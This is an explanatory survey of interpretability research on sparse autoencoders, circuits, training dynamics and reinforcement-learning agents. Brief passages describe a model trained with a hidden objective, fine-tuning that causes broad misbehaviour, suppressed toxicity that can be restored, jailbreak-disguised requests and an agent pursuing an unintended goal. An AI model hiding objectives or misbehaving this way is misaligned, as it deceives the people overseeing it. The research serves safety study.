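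None of these studies can show which dictionary is right, because nobody knows the true features of a language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) returned to artificial data, where the true features are known. Conjecture's researchers had used twice as many directions as dimensions and recovered nearly all of them. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 times as many, with 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions and 20 active at a time. By the compressed sensing formula in *Toy Models of Superposition*, that is about the most directions that 100 dimensions allow at this sparsity, ignoring the formula's unknown constant.

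| Type of SAE | Recovered when all features are equally common | Recovered when some are much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

The TopK result shows that the equal-frequency version of the task was possible. Yet the SAEs that failed it still explained about 67% of the variance, and one of them found only 3 of the 3,200 directions. With uneven frequencies, which are more realistic, every type of SAE found mostly the most common features. So good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features, and it is most likely to miss the rare ones that a neuron problem might be about.

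### Good labels on random networks

Labelling a unit was the easiest part of the neuron problems, and SAE features usually score well on it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked what a good score means by training SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. The models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE, and they scored the labels by fuzzing.

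In the larger models, random and trained networks had similar scores. A control gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, and the scores fell to near chance. This suggests that random networks do well because they still turn each occurrence of "Paris" into related activations. An SAE can then learn a feature for the token "Paris", and the label "the word Paris" will be accurate. But the feature describes the text, not anything the network has learned to compute.

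Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many distinct tokens activate each feature. In trained models, this number grew in later layers, as expected if the features become more abstract. In random models, most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Label scores don't capture this difference, so a high average score doesn't show that an SAE has found learned features. In the smallest models, however, label scores did separate trained from random networks, as Bricken and colleagues had found for their one-layer model.

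Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the language model. In one version, they fixed the feature directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another, they fixed the encoder's directions. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each feature direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, their baselines came close to fully trained SAEs:

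| Measure | Baselines | Trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Label score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Calling the soft-frozen SAEs "random" overstates how constrained they are. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction that training favours, so these SAEs have plenty of room to learn. The fully frozen versions are a stricter test, although training still changes part of each SAE. The results are clearer evidence against the tests than against SAEs, because a test that a half-random dictionary can pass can't show that a dictionary is right.

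### Concepts that already have a name

If SAEs find the concepts that a model uses, they should help with tasks that people care about for other reasons, such as probing. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no probing tasks, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, they trained a classifier on the SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two answers. They compared it with five ordinary methods that use the model's activations directly.

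To make the comparison fair, they imagined a researcher who tries every available method, keeps whichever does best on validation data, and then uses it on new data. Adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average score, and the researcher would have chosen one for 14 of the 113 tasks. SAE probes also gave no meaningful advantage when training examples were very few, classes were imbalanced or some training labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test texts were of a different kind from the training texts, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

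One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, with the language changed in the test sentences. The SAE probe used eight features, including one for materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature that a language model judged most relevant improved the result, so the probe had picked up accidental patterns in the training data. *Takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* reports that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the researchers found a strong baseline, and that they had really wanted SAEs to win.

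Nanda's team at Google DeepMind (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on a safety problem, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on harmful and harmless requests, some disguised with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), then tested them on other requests with jailbreaks the probes had not seen. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new requests, and training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

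An ordinary probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on the new requests. This suggests that the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent, so the problem was not only how the earlier probe chose its features. The result is direct evidence that the SAE was incomplete on an important concept.

Steering is a causal test, because the researcher changes an activation and checks whether the output changes as intended. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features in two Gemma 2 models. It tested how well each method detected a concept in text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and how well each method made a model work the concept into its answers. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score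 was the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a 0 on any of them made the overall score 0.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
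| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Using labelled examples to choose the SAE feature for each concept made detection much better, which suggests that many of the original labels were poor. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels partly explain the SAEs' low scores. But counting words detected the concepts just as well, so many of the concepts were probably closely tied to particular words. The linear probe detected concepts very well but was worse than SAEs at steering.

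Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, gave a partial rebuttal. They labelled Gemma 2's SAE features by matching them to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, and chose a steering strength for each feature separately. With these labels, SAE features came close to LoRA's score on AxBench but remained below prompting. This shows that SAEs contain some features that steer well. It is weaker evidence about whether an SAE has a good feature for a concept chosen in advance, because the method keeps only the 50 best matches between features and tags.

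### Concepts that nobody has named yet

Defenders of SAEs argue that these tests are a poor way to judge them. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied to the DeepMind team that even a perfect SAE might not beat an ordinary probe. He saw little reason to expect interpretability to improve on a probe trained on good labelled examples, which is already well suited to a known concept. He thought the result was evidence about where interpretability helps rather than about SAEs.

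One alternative is discovery, where a researcher has no label to start from. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction in its title. In a small example of discovery, Smith and colleagues at DeepMind used SAE probes and quickly found that the harmful and harmless requests differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, so they cleaned up the data. However, they think they could have found the problem without SAEs given more time, and Kantamneni and colleagues found such patterns with simpler methods.

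Anthropic researchers had tested discovery more formally, by training a model with a hidden objective and asking teams who didn't know the objective to find it. SAEs helped, but Marks acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning was also a good method. SAEs are harder to judge on discovery than on probing, because the researcher doesn't know what there was to find.

Marks expects only about 35% of the value of interpretability to come from discovering unexpected problems. He expects more from cases where the concept is known but no data isolates it. For example, a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies may rely on gender. In earlier work, he and his co-authors had looked through the classifier's SAE features and switched off those related to gender, without needing labelled examples of gender. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too.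 Marks said this made him less confident that the method would work on harder problems but didn't undermine the argument in principle. One person who replied questioned whether the situation would arise often, since people could usually create the missing data with some effort.

### Sparse circuits made of neurons

The neuron problems also covered how a network computes what a unit represents. An SAE makes this harder to work out in one respect, because its features are not components of the model. Researchers have to trace how features in one layer affect features in another through the model's real weights, and the SAE's reconstruction always misses some of the activation. Anthropic's attribution graphs, which trace features this way, gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried.

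Neurons don't have this problem, since they are part of the model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2025), Arora, Wu, Steinhardt and Schwettmann argued that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. Earlier comparisons had suggested that a circuit needs far fewer SAE features than neurons, but some of those comparisons counted coordinates of the MLP layer's output, after the layer has compressed its result back into the residual stream, instead of hidden neurons. Arora and colleagues used the hidden neurons and a more accurate way of estimating each one's effect. On a subject-verb agreement task, about 100 neurons were enough to control the answer. On prompts about the capital of the state containing a given city, they found small groups of neurons for the intermediate step from city to state, and steering those groups changed the answer.

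This is consistent with the evidence that neurons are polysemantic. A neuron that responds to citations, Korean text and HTTP requests can still have one clear role on a Korean sentence, because the other two features are absent. A circuit for one kind of prompt can therefore be small even though no neuron in it has a single meaning across all text. The result brings back the question of which neurons matter for a behaviour, which is similar to the questions in category 2 of the list. It doesn't answer items such as 1.1 and 4.32, which were about explaining a neuron or one of its features from the weights.

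### Models trained to be readable

Another approach is to change the model so that its neurons are easier to explain, as Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did with weight-sparse transformers. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which limits how much it can mix unrelated features.

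For each of a set of simple Python tasks, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task, replacing everything else with its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar overall error. One of them decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, and it works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first layer read the opening mark. One fires on either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
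2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which tells the model which mark to write.

The circuit for nested brackets computes nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and cause the model to make mistakes, and it did. The neuron problems were meant to produce this kind of answer, a full account of a mechanism that is located in the weights and can be used to predict a mistake.

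Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and the models they studied are tiny by current standards. They also began linking a sparse model to an ordinary one, so that an explanation of the sparse model might apply to the ordinary one, but the results are preliminary. The method serves the aim of items 4.42 to 4.44 better than widening the MLP layer does, but it still doesn't explain a model that anyone uses.

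### The old questions in the 2025 review

Sharkey and colleagues' 2025 review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treats reverse engineering as three tasks: dividing a network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. Several of the 2022 problems reappear under these headings.

| 2022 items | Original question | Question in the 2025 review |
|---|---|---|
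| 4.31, 9.60 | Which neurons or directions represent a feature? | How should researchers divide a network so that the parts match its real mechanisms? |
| 4.37–4.41 | Does SoLU make neurons easier to interpret? | Can people train models that are easy to divide into parts without losing ability? |
| 6.37, 9.59 | When do a neuron's top examples mislead? | How can a description cover a part's causes and effects as well as the text that activates it? |
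| 6.46 | Is a proposed circuit the true one? | What tests can validate an explanation? |
| 6.39, 6.47 | Can software label neurons and find circuits? | How much of the whole process can people automate? |

The review also describes many faults in sparse dictionary methods, none of which could have appeared on the 2022 list. According to the review, these methods reconstruct activations imperfectly, take a lot of compute to apply to large models, assume that features are linear, and leave the geometry of the features unexplained. They also divide up activations rather than the computation that produces them.

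The reworded questions are broader than the originals. A newcomer could make progress on problem 9.59 in two weeks by comparing a neuron's top examples in two collections of text, but nobody could settle in that time what makes a good description of a network's parts. The review also gives much more space to uses of interpretability, such as monitoring models and predicting their behaviour, and to its role in policy, which the 2022 list hardly mentions.

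### The DeepMind team changes direction

Smith and colleagues announced in the same 2025 post that Nanda's team was making fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They had hoped that if SAEs were going to be useful for ambitious goals, the method would already have made something new possible. They speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but they didn't call SAEs useless and planned to keep using them, particularly to investigate puzzling behaviour. They wanted future SAE research to focus on understanding the method's faults instead of improving reconstruction scores.

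In the discussion, Nanda wrote that the probing result was not the only thing that had changed his mind. Several attempts at practical tasks had also failed, SAEs had shown many separate faults, and the successes seemed niche or contrived, apart from those that involved discovery. He argued that good uses should be easier to find if SAEs were as good as people had hoped. Marks replied that some of this evidence should lower people's expectations of interpretability as a whole. He also agreed that people who had hoped for an exhaustive list of a model's features had good reason to be disappointed.

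In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a wider change in Nanda's team, from trying to reverse-engineer models in full to working on problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for those problems, and tries simple methods before complicated ones. It released a new set of SAEs and related tools for Google's Gemma 3 models the same month, so it has not abandoned dictionaries.

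By this standard, few of the neuron problems would be worth a researcher's time, because explaining a single neuron rarely helps with a task that anyone has set. Items 6.49 to 6.58, which compare two models, do meet the standard, and Smith and colleagues named such comparisons among the directions they wanted to explore. Days later, Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse weights, argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should still aim to understand networks completely, and that circuits like the one for quotation marks are evidence of progress.

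## What happened to the problems on training, image models and game-playing agents?

Categories 5 (how networks change during training), 7 (image models) and 8 (agents that learn from reward) of the 2022 list make up 78 of the tracker's 339 rows. In the Coda copy, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, only one of the 78 rows, 8.10, has a named volunteer. Nanda had not pushed newcomers towards these areas. In *200 COP in MI* he guessed that extra effort should go to language models before image models. He also thought reinforcement learning was plausibly a bad first project, and that a problem rated B there would be harder than one rated B elsewhere.

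| Items | Problem | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7, 5.8, 5.12–5.14 | Explain and track the abrupt formation of induction circuits | Partly solved |
| 5.9–5.11 | Trace circuits back to a network's starting weights | No known work |
| 5.15, 5.17–5.21 | Explain what fine-tuning changes | Partly solved |
| 5.22, 5.24–5.28, 5.31 | Find phase changes in other circuits and abilities | Partly solved |
| 5.32 | Test whether smooth scaling hides many small phase changes | Partly solved |
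| 7.4–7.6, 7.14 | Extend the work on hand-written curve detectors | No known work |
| 7.7, 7.8, 7.12, 7.16, 7.17 | Explain neuron families, polysemantic neurons, CLIP's attention heads and diffusion models | Partly solved |
| 8.1, 8.4 | Interpret a chess network | Partly solved |
| 8.2, 8.3, 8.6, 8.7, 8.9, 8.10 | Interpret various other agents | No known work |
| 8.5 | Explain an agent that learned the wrong goal | Partly solved |
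| 8.8 | Apply circuit methods to a decision transformer | Partly solved |
| 8.11–8.13 | Interpret CarperAI's language model | Lapsed |
| 8.15 | Find out whether a model-free agent plans | Solved |
| 8.16, 8.21 | Interpret a gridworld agent, and study an agent during training | Partly solved |

### How an induction circuit forms

An induction circuit pairs a previous token head with an induction head in a later layer, which needs the first head's output to work. Items 5.12 to 5.14 are about how this pair forms during training.

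Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris argued in 2022 that circuits with several parts should form abruptly, because each part is useless without the others. Suppose a circuit has two parts, *a* and *b*, its output is *a* × *b*, the right output is 1, and training lowers the squared error. Each part then improves at a rate proportional to the size of the other. If both start at 0.01, the output at four equally spaced times is 0.0001, 0.01, 0.50 and 0.99. The output is nearly flat over the first interval, although both parts grow tenfold. If *b* is 1 from the start, the output reaches 0.90 within the first interval, without a plateau.

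Item 5.7 is to find evidence for this argument in more complex models. In *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* (2024), Singh and colleagues trained small transformers while holding chosen activations fixed, much like fixing *b* in the example, and watched how the rest of the circuit developed. They identified three sub-circuits whose interaction produces the phase change, and used them to explain why its timing depends on the data.

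Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, used a measure that requires no knowledge of the circuit, the local learning coefficient. It describes how quickly the set of weights that perform nearly as well as the trained ones shrinks as the tolerated error shrinks. If the error near the trained weights is *w*₁² + *w*₂⁴ and a third weight has no effect, cutting the tolerated error by a factor of 16 cuts the range of *w*₁ by a factor of 4 and the range of *w*₂ by a factor of 2, and leaves the range of *w*₃ unchanged. The three weights contribute ½, ¼ and 0 to the coefficient. In a two-layer attention-only language model, plateaus in the coefficient divided training into stages. The model first learned common word pairs, then longer phrases, then formed previous token heads, and then induction heads.

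This gives a general progress measure, but nobody seems to have predicted from the starting weights which heads will pair up, as item 5.13 requires.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits through the training of larger models, the Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Abilities such as indirect object identification (IOI), and the types of head behind them, also appeared on a regular schedule, after similar amounts of text regardless of model size. Individual heads sometimes lost their roles to others later in training, while the overall algorithm stayed the same. A circuit diagram made at one checkpoint can therefore name the wrong heads a few checkpoints later, even if it still describes the algorithm correctly.

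The best example of another phase change comes from BERT. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) that some of its attention heads abruptly begin to follow grammatical relations during training, and that grammatical ability improves soon afterwards. Suppressing this attention pattern with an extra training penalty kept the ability from developing normally, which is causal evidence that the two are linked. Suppressing it only briefly, early in training, produced a better final model.

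### Does a smooth curve hide many small jumps?

In the quantization model, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network learns discrete skills, each all at once, in order of how often they are useful. If the *k*th skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^(α+1), the error after learning the first *n* skills is roughly proportional to 1/*n*^α. With α = 1 and the first skill's frequency set to 1, the remaining error is 0.095 after ten skills and 0.00995 after a hundred. The eleventh skill removes 9% of the remaining error, and the hundred-and-first removes 1%, so the error curve looks smoother as the network improves even though it still learns each skill all at once.

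Michaud and colleagues built artificial tasks where this happens by design. For real language models, they grouped tokens whose predictions would improve with similar weight changes, and treated each group as a skill. The groups' frequencies roughly followed the kind of power law the theory needs, a result they called tentative. They also found that models suddenly learn to predict some tokens above a certain size, but improve gradually on others as size increases. The gradual tokens could depend on many skills at once, or they could be counterexamples to the theory. Telling these explanations apart would require an independent way to count skills.

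*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) studies one model over time, as item 5.32 does. It splits the change in loss along different directions in weight space and groups examples whose loss changes in similar ways. Some groups show sudden improvements that aren't visible in the total loss, and the groups correspond to recognisable skills in arithmetic and English. This supports the hypothesis that sudden improvements are common, but nobody has yet shown that they add up to most of the measured loss curve.

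The choice of measure complicates the benchmark item, 5.31. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) found that more than 92% of the abrupt abilities reported on a large benchmark appeared under two all-or-nothing scores, and that many became gradual under smoother ones. A sudden jump in a score is therefore weak evidence that a circuit formed suddenly.

### What fine-tuning changes

In *200 COP in MI*, Nanda guessed that fine-tuning mostly rewires, strengthens or weakens existing circuits rather than building new ones. The improved object-tracking circuit that Prakash and colleagues found fits this guess.

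In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on toy models, as item 5.15 proposes. They compiled some models from known programs and trained others on artificial grammars, so they knew which abilities each model had before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually left the old ability intact and added a small "wrapper" that hid it. A few more training steps on a task where the ability was useful brought it back.

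Preference training seems to work in a similar way in GPT-2 Medium. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained the model to avoid toxic text and found that the neurons promoting toxic words had hardly changed. Small shifts elsewhere in the model kept activations out of the range that triggers these neurons. When they increased the input weights of a few of these neurons, the toxic text returned.

These studies mostly concern abilities that the model already had. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) instead used mathematical tasks on which the original model did badly. Fine-tuning kept most of the circuits' components but changed many of the connections between them. Nanda's guess still holds in a weak sense, though when enough connections change, it is hard to say whether a circuit is old or new.

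Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), including Nanda, found an answer to item 5.21, on phase changes during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned models on narrowly harmful data such as bad medical advice, which made the models behave badly on unrelated questions too. When they restricted the fine-tuning to a single added direction in one layer, this direction rotated abruptly during training, and the general misbehaviour appeared at about the same time.

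### Curve detectors and CLIP

Early interpretability research was mostly about image classifiers, especially InceptionV1. InceptionV1 has curve detectors, which are neurons that each respond to curves at a particular angle. OpenAI researchers had explained the roughly 50,000 parameters behind them well enough to write replacement weights by hand and recover most of the original performance. Items 7.4 and 7.5 are to improve these handwritten weights and write others like them, and nobody seems to have published an attempt.

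In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the model's early layers and found curve detectors for angles that no single neuron covered. The known family of curve detectors had gaps because researchers had looked only at neurons. The SAEs also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features, which partly answers item 7.8. In a second paper that year, Gorton grouped features that respond to rotated or reflected versions of the same pattern. Item 7.7 concerns this kind of symmetry, but Nanda had asked about late layers, where the symmetries might be conceptual, and the paper studied an early layer.

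Item 7.12 is to explain the attention heads in the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) split the final image vector into a sum of contributions from each head and each patch of the image. CLIP represents images and text as vectors in the same space, so they could describe a head by searching for texts whose vectors account for its outputs. They found that some heads specialise in shape, colour, counting or location.

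The work also included a causal test on separating water birds from land birds, a task where a classifier can go wrong by relying on the background. Replacing the outputs of CLIP's location heads with their averages made CLIP rely on the background less. The problem remains only partly solved, because the method describes what heads add to the final vector but not how earlier layers produce the information those heads use.

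Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) applied SAEs to SDXL Turbo, a diffusion model that generates images from noise, and found that different blocks handle composition, fine detail, and colour and style. This finding is close to the style neurons of item 7.17, but it concerns blocks and learned features rather than neurons.

### Does a Sokoban agent plan?

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each sits on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible. Guez and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) trained a network to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning, so it received rewards for its moves but had no simulator for trying them out in advance. The network runs its three layers three times before every move, and each pass is called a "tick".

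It played as well as systems with built-in planning, and solved more levels when it had to wait before its first move. Both results suggest planning, but a large collection of learned shortcuts might also produce them. Item 8.15 is to train and interpret a small model of this kind and find evidence for or against planning.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) required a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They guessed that the network would store its plan square by square. For each square, they recorded which way the player would next step onto it and which way a box would next leave it, labeling each as up, down, left, right or never.

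Bush and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict these answers from the network's activations. For each square, the simplest probe reads only the 32 numbers a layer stores there, so it has 160 weights and little capacity to compute a plan itself. The probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board. The researchers drew the predictions as arrows, which usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. If the agent had to wait five moves, the predictions improved over the 15 extra ticks. In some levels the arrows first showed an obvious route, then switched to a longer one that worked.

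To test whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. They counted an attempt as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size.

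| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's, with probe directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's, with random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's, with probe directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's, with random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random directions worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely, so some of the effect probably comes from disturbing the short route in any way. The probe directions still did much better, except perhaps for boxes in the first layer.

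Bush and colleagues also probed the agent at 50 points during the first part of its training. The agent began to benefit from waiting only once its plans had become readable. This partly answers item 8.21, on extending an explanation of a finished agent to its training.

### From a readable plan to an algorithm

At about the same time, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, studied the same type of network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They tested it on standard hard levels instead of handmade ones. Their probe for box movements was over 90% accurate up to 50 steps ahead. Changing the activations to alter a box's direction worked 49% of the time, or 82% if they tried all three alternative directions and counted it as a success when any of them worked.

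The corresponding figures for the player's direction were 7% and 21%, far below those of Bush and colleagues. Much of the difference comes from the levels. In the handmade levels, the player first had to walk to the boxes, so the only decision was its route. In ordinary levels, the box the player has to push mostly determines its steps.

Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the agent often walks in circles at the start of a level. Its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times, so circling seems to give the agent more time to plan. To check, they trained an agent with a smaller penalty for standing still than for walking. It replaced some of its circling with standing still and wasted about the same number of steps in total.

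They distinguished having a plan from searching, which they defined as generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the one with the highest value. They found no sign that the network stored a value for each plan, and the levels on which waiting helped weren't the ones where a standard search program had to examine more positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search explicitly.

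A second FAR.AI paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), then read part of the algorithm from the weights. It found that probes were unnecessary because 59 of the network's 96 channels (grids of numbers, 32 per layer) represent future movement directly. For example, a high value on a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will move right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the 59, to match the number of channels, lowered it by 41.3%.

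The weights between these channels build the plan from both ends. In a simplified corridor of five squares, a box on square 1 has to move right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4 to reach a target on square 5. The network first marks square 1, where the box is, and square 4, next to the target. One set of weights extends the mark on square 1 forwards to square 2, and another extends the mark on square 4 backwards to square 3, which completes the path. Walls add negative values, which the same weights pass back along a path, so a route that runs into a wall disappears and another can replace it.

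If two routes leave the same square, the channels for the two directions suppress each other and only the stronger one stays active. Removing the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active.

They also used the explanation to get the network to solve a 40 × 40 level, though they had trained it only on 10 × 10 boards, where paths are short. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 kept longer paths stable. They found the same kinds of weights in four more networks trained from different random initial weights.

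Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this network is a mesa-optimiser, an AI system that has learned to pursue a goal by internal reasoning. That is a strong claim for what they found. The values in the channels work somewhat like estimates of how good a move is, but they don't include the small penalty the agent gets for every step. The network prefers short routes because their two halves meet sooner, and the researchers were able to use this to make it take a longer route. It compares routes, but not quite in the sense used in the 2024 paper's definition of search.

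Item 8.15 is solved, since it required only evidence for or against planning. The algorithm is only partly explained, because another 21 channels have no known role and the account of how the parts interact rests partly on individual examples. The same work also answers much of item 8.16, because Sokoban is a grid game and the agent was trained with a policy gradient method (one that adjusts the agent's choices directly).

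### Looking ahead in chess

Items 8.1 and 8.4 concern Leela Chess Zero, an open copy of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Nanda wanted people to find features in it and, ideally, explain how it computes one. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the part of Leela that suggests a move, run without a search program. It used tactical puzzles with one best line of play, in which a player who ignored the later moves would probably choose the wrong move.

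Three kinds of evidence suggested that the chess-playing network looks ahead. Activation patching showed that activations on the squares where later moves of the best line would land had unusually large effects on the network's choice of first move. Some attention heads carried information from those squares back to the square of the first move, and blocking a single such connection noticeably lowered the odds of the correct move. Finally, a probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

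Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that favour looking ahead, so the result doesn't show how often Leela does this in ordinary positions. They also studied only one line of play at a time and didn't describe the algorithm. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis and found information about positions up to seven moves ahead. It also found evidence that Leela considers more than one line, though how far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

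*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles that Leela solves in its middle layers and then gets wrong in its final output. It concludes that the look-ahead still operates on these puzzles, but learned preferences for certain kinds of move override it. Someone who found the look-ahead circuit and assumed it controlled the output would have predicted these moves wrongly.

### A mouse that goes to the wrong corner

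Item 8.5 is to explain an agent that has misgeneralised its goal, so that it remains competent in new situations but pursues something its designers didn't intend. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When it appeared elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner.

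Mini and colleagues found eleven channels in the middle of the network that track where the cheese is. By changing these channels, they could partly control where the agent went without retraining it. They say the network has several goals, and that the position of the cheese and the layout of the maze influence which one the agent pursues. The problem is partly solved, because researchers understand the cheese circuit much better than why the agent goes to the corner in a given maze. The review *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents* calls this paper an exception, since researchers had seldom looked for concepts inside model-free agents.

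Nanda had suggested two simpler starting points: small gridworld agents (8.6) and an agent that plays the platform game CoinRun and runs to where the coin used to be (8.7). Neither seems to have led to a published explanation.

### Problems that lost their object

In December 2022, few outsiders could examine a language model trained on human preferences. CarperAI, an open-source group, planned to release one, which Nanda described as "forthcoming" in *200 COP in MI*. Items 8.11 to 8.13 are about how it would differ from an ordinary model, whether it had circuits for long-term planning, and how its reward model worked. The model never came into use among interpretability researchers, but companies soon released many other preference-trained models that researchers could use to study the same questions.

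Planning, the subject of problem 8.12, is the clearest case. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku activates features for possible rhyming words before it begins a line of rhyming verse. When they suppressed one of these features, the model ended the line with a different word and wrote the rest of the line to fit it.

Item 8.10, on algorithm distillation, had a related problem. In algorithm distillation, a transformer learns from records of other agents' training and then improves at a new task within a single prompt. Victor Levoso and others signed up in April 2023, but they first had to rebuild the method from the paper, and the tracker lists no result.

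Decision transformers, which choose actions given a target reward, were easier to obtain. Joseph Bloom began *Decision Transformer Interpretability* as the final project of a training course. Its one-layer model was small enough for him to trace some behaviours on a simple grid task to particular components. The matching problem, 8.8, is the only one of the 22 missing from the tracker's page for the *RL interpretability* category, probably because the page hides problems with logged work.
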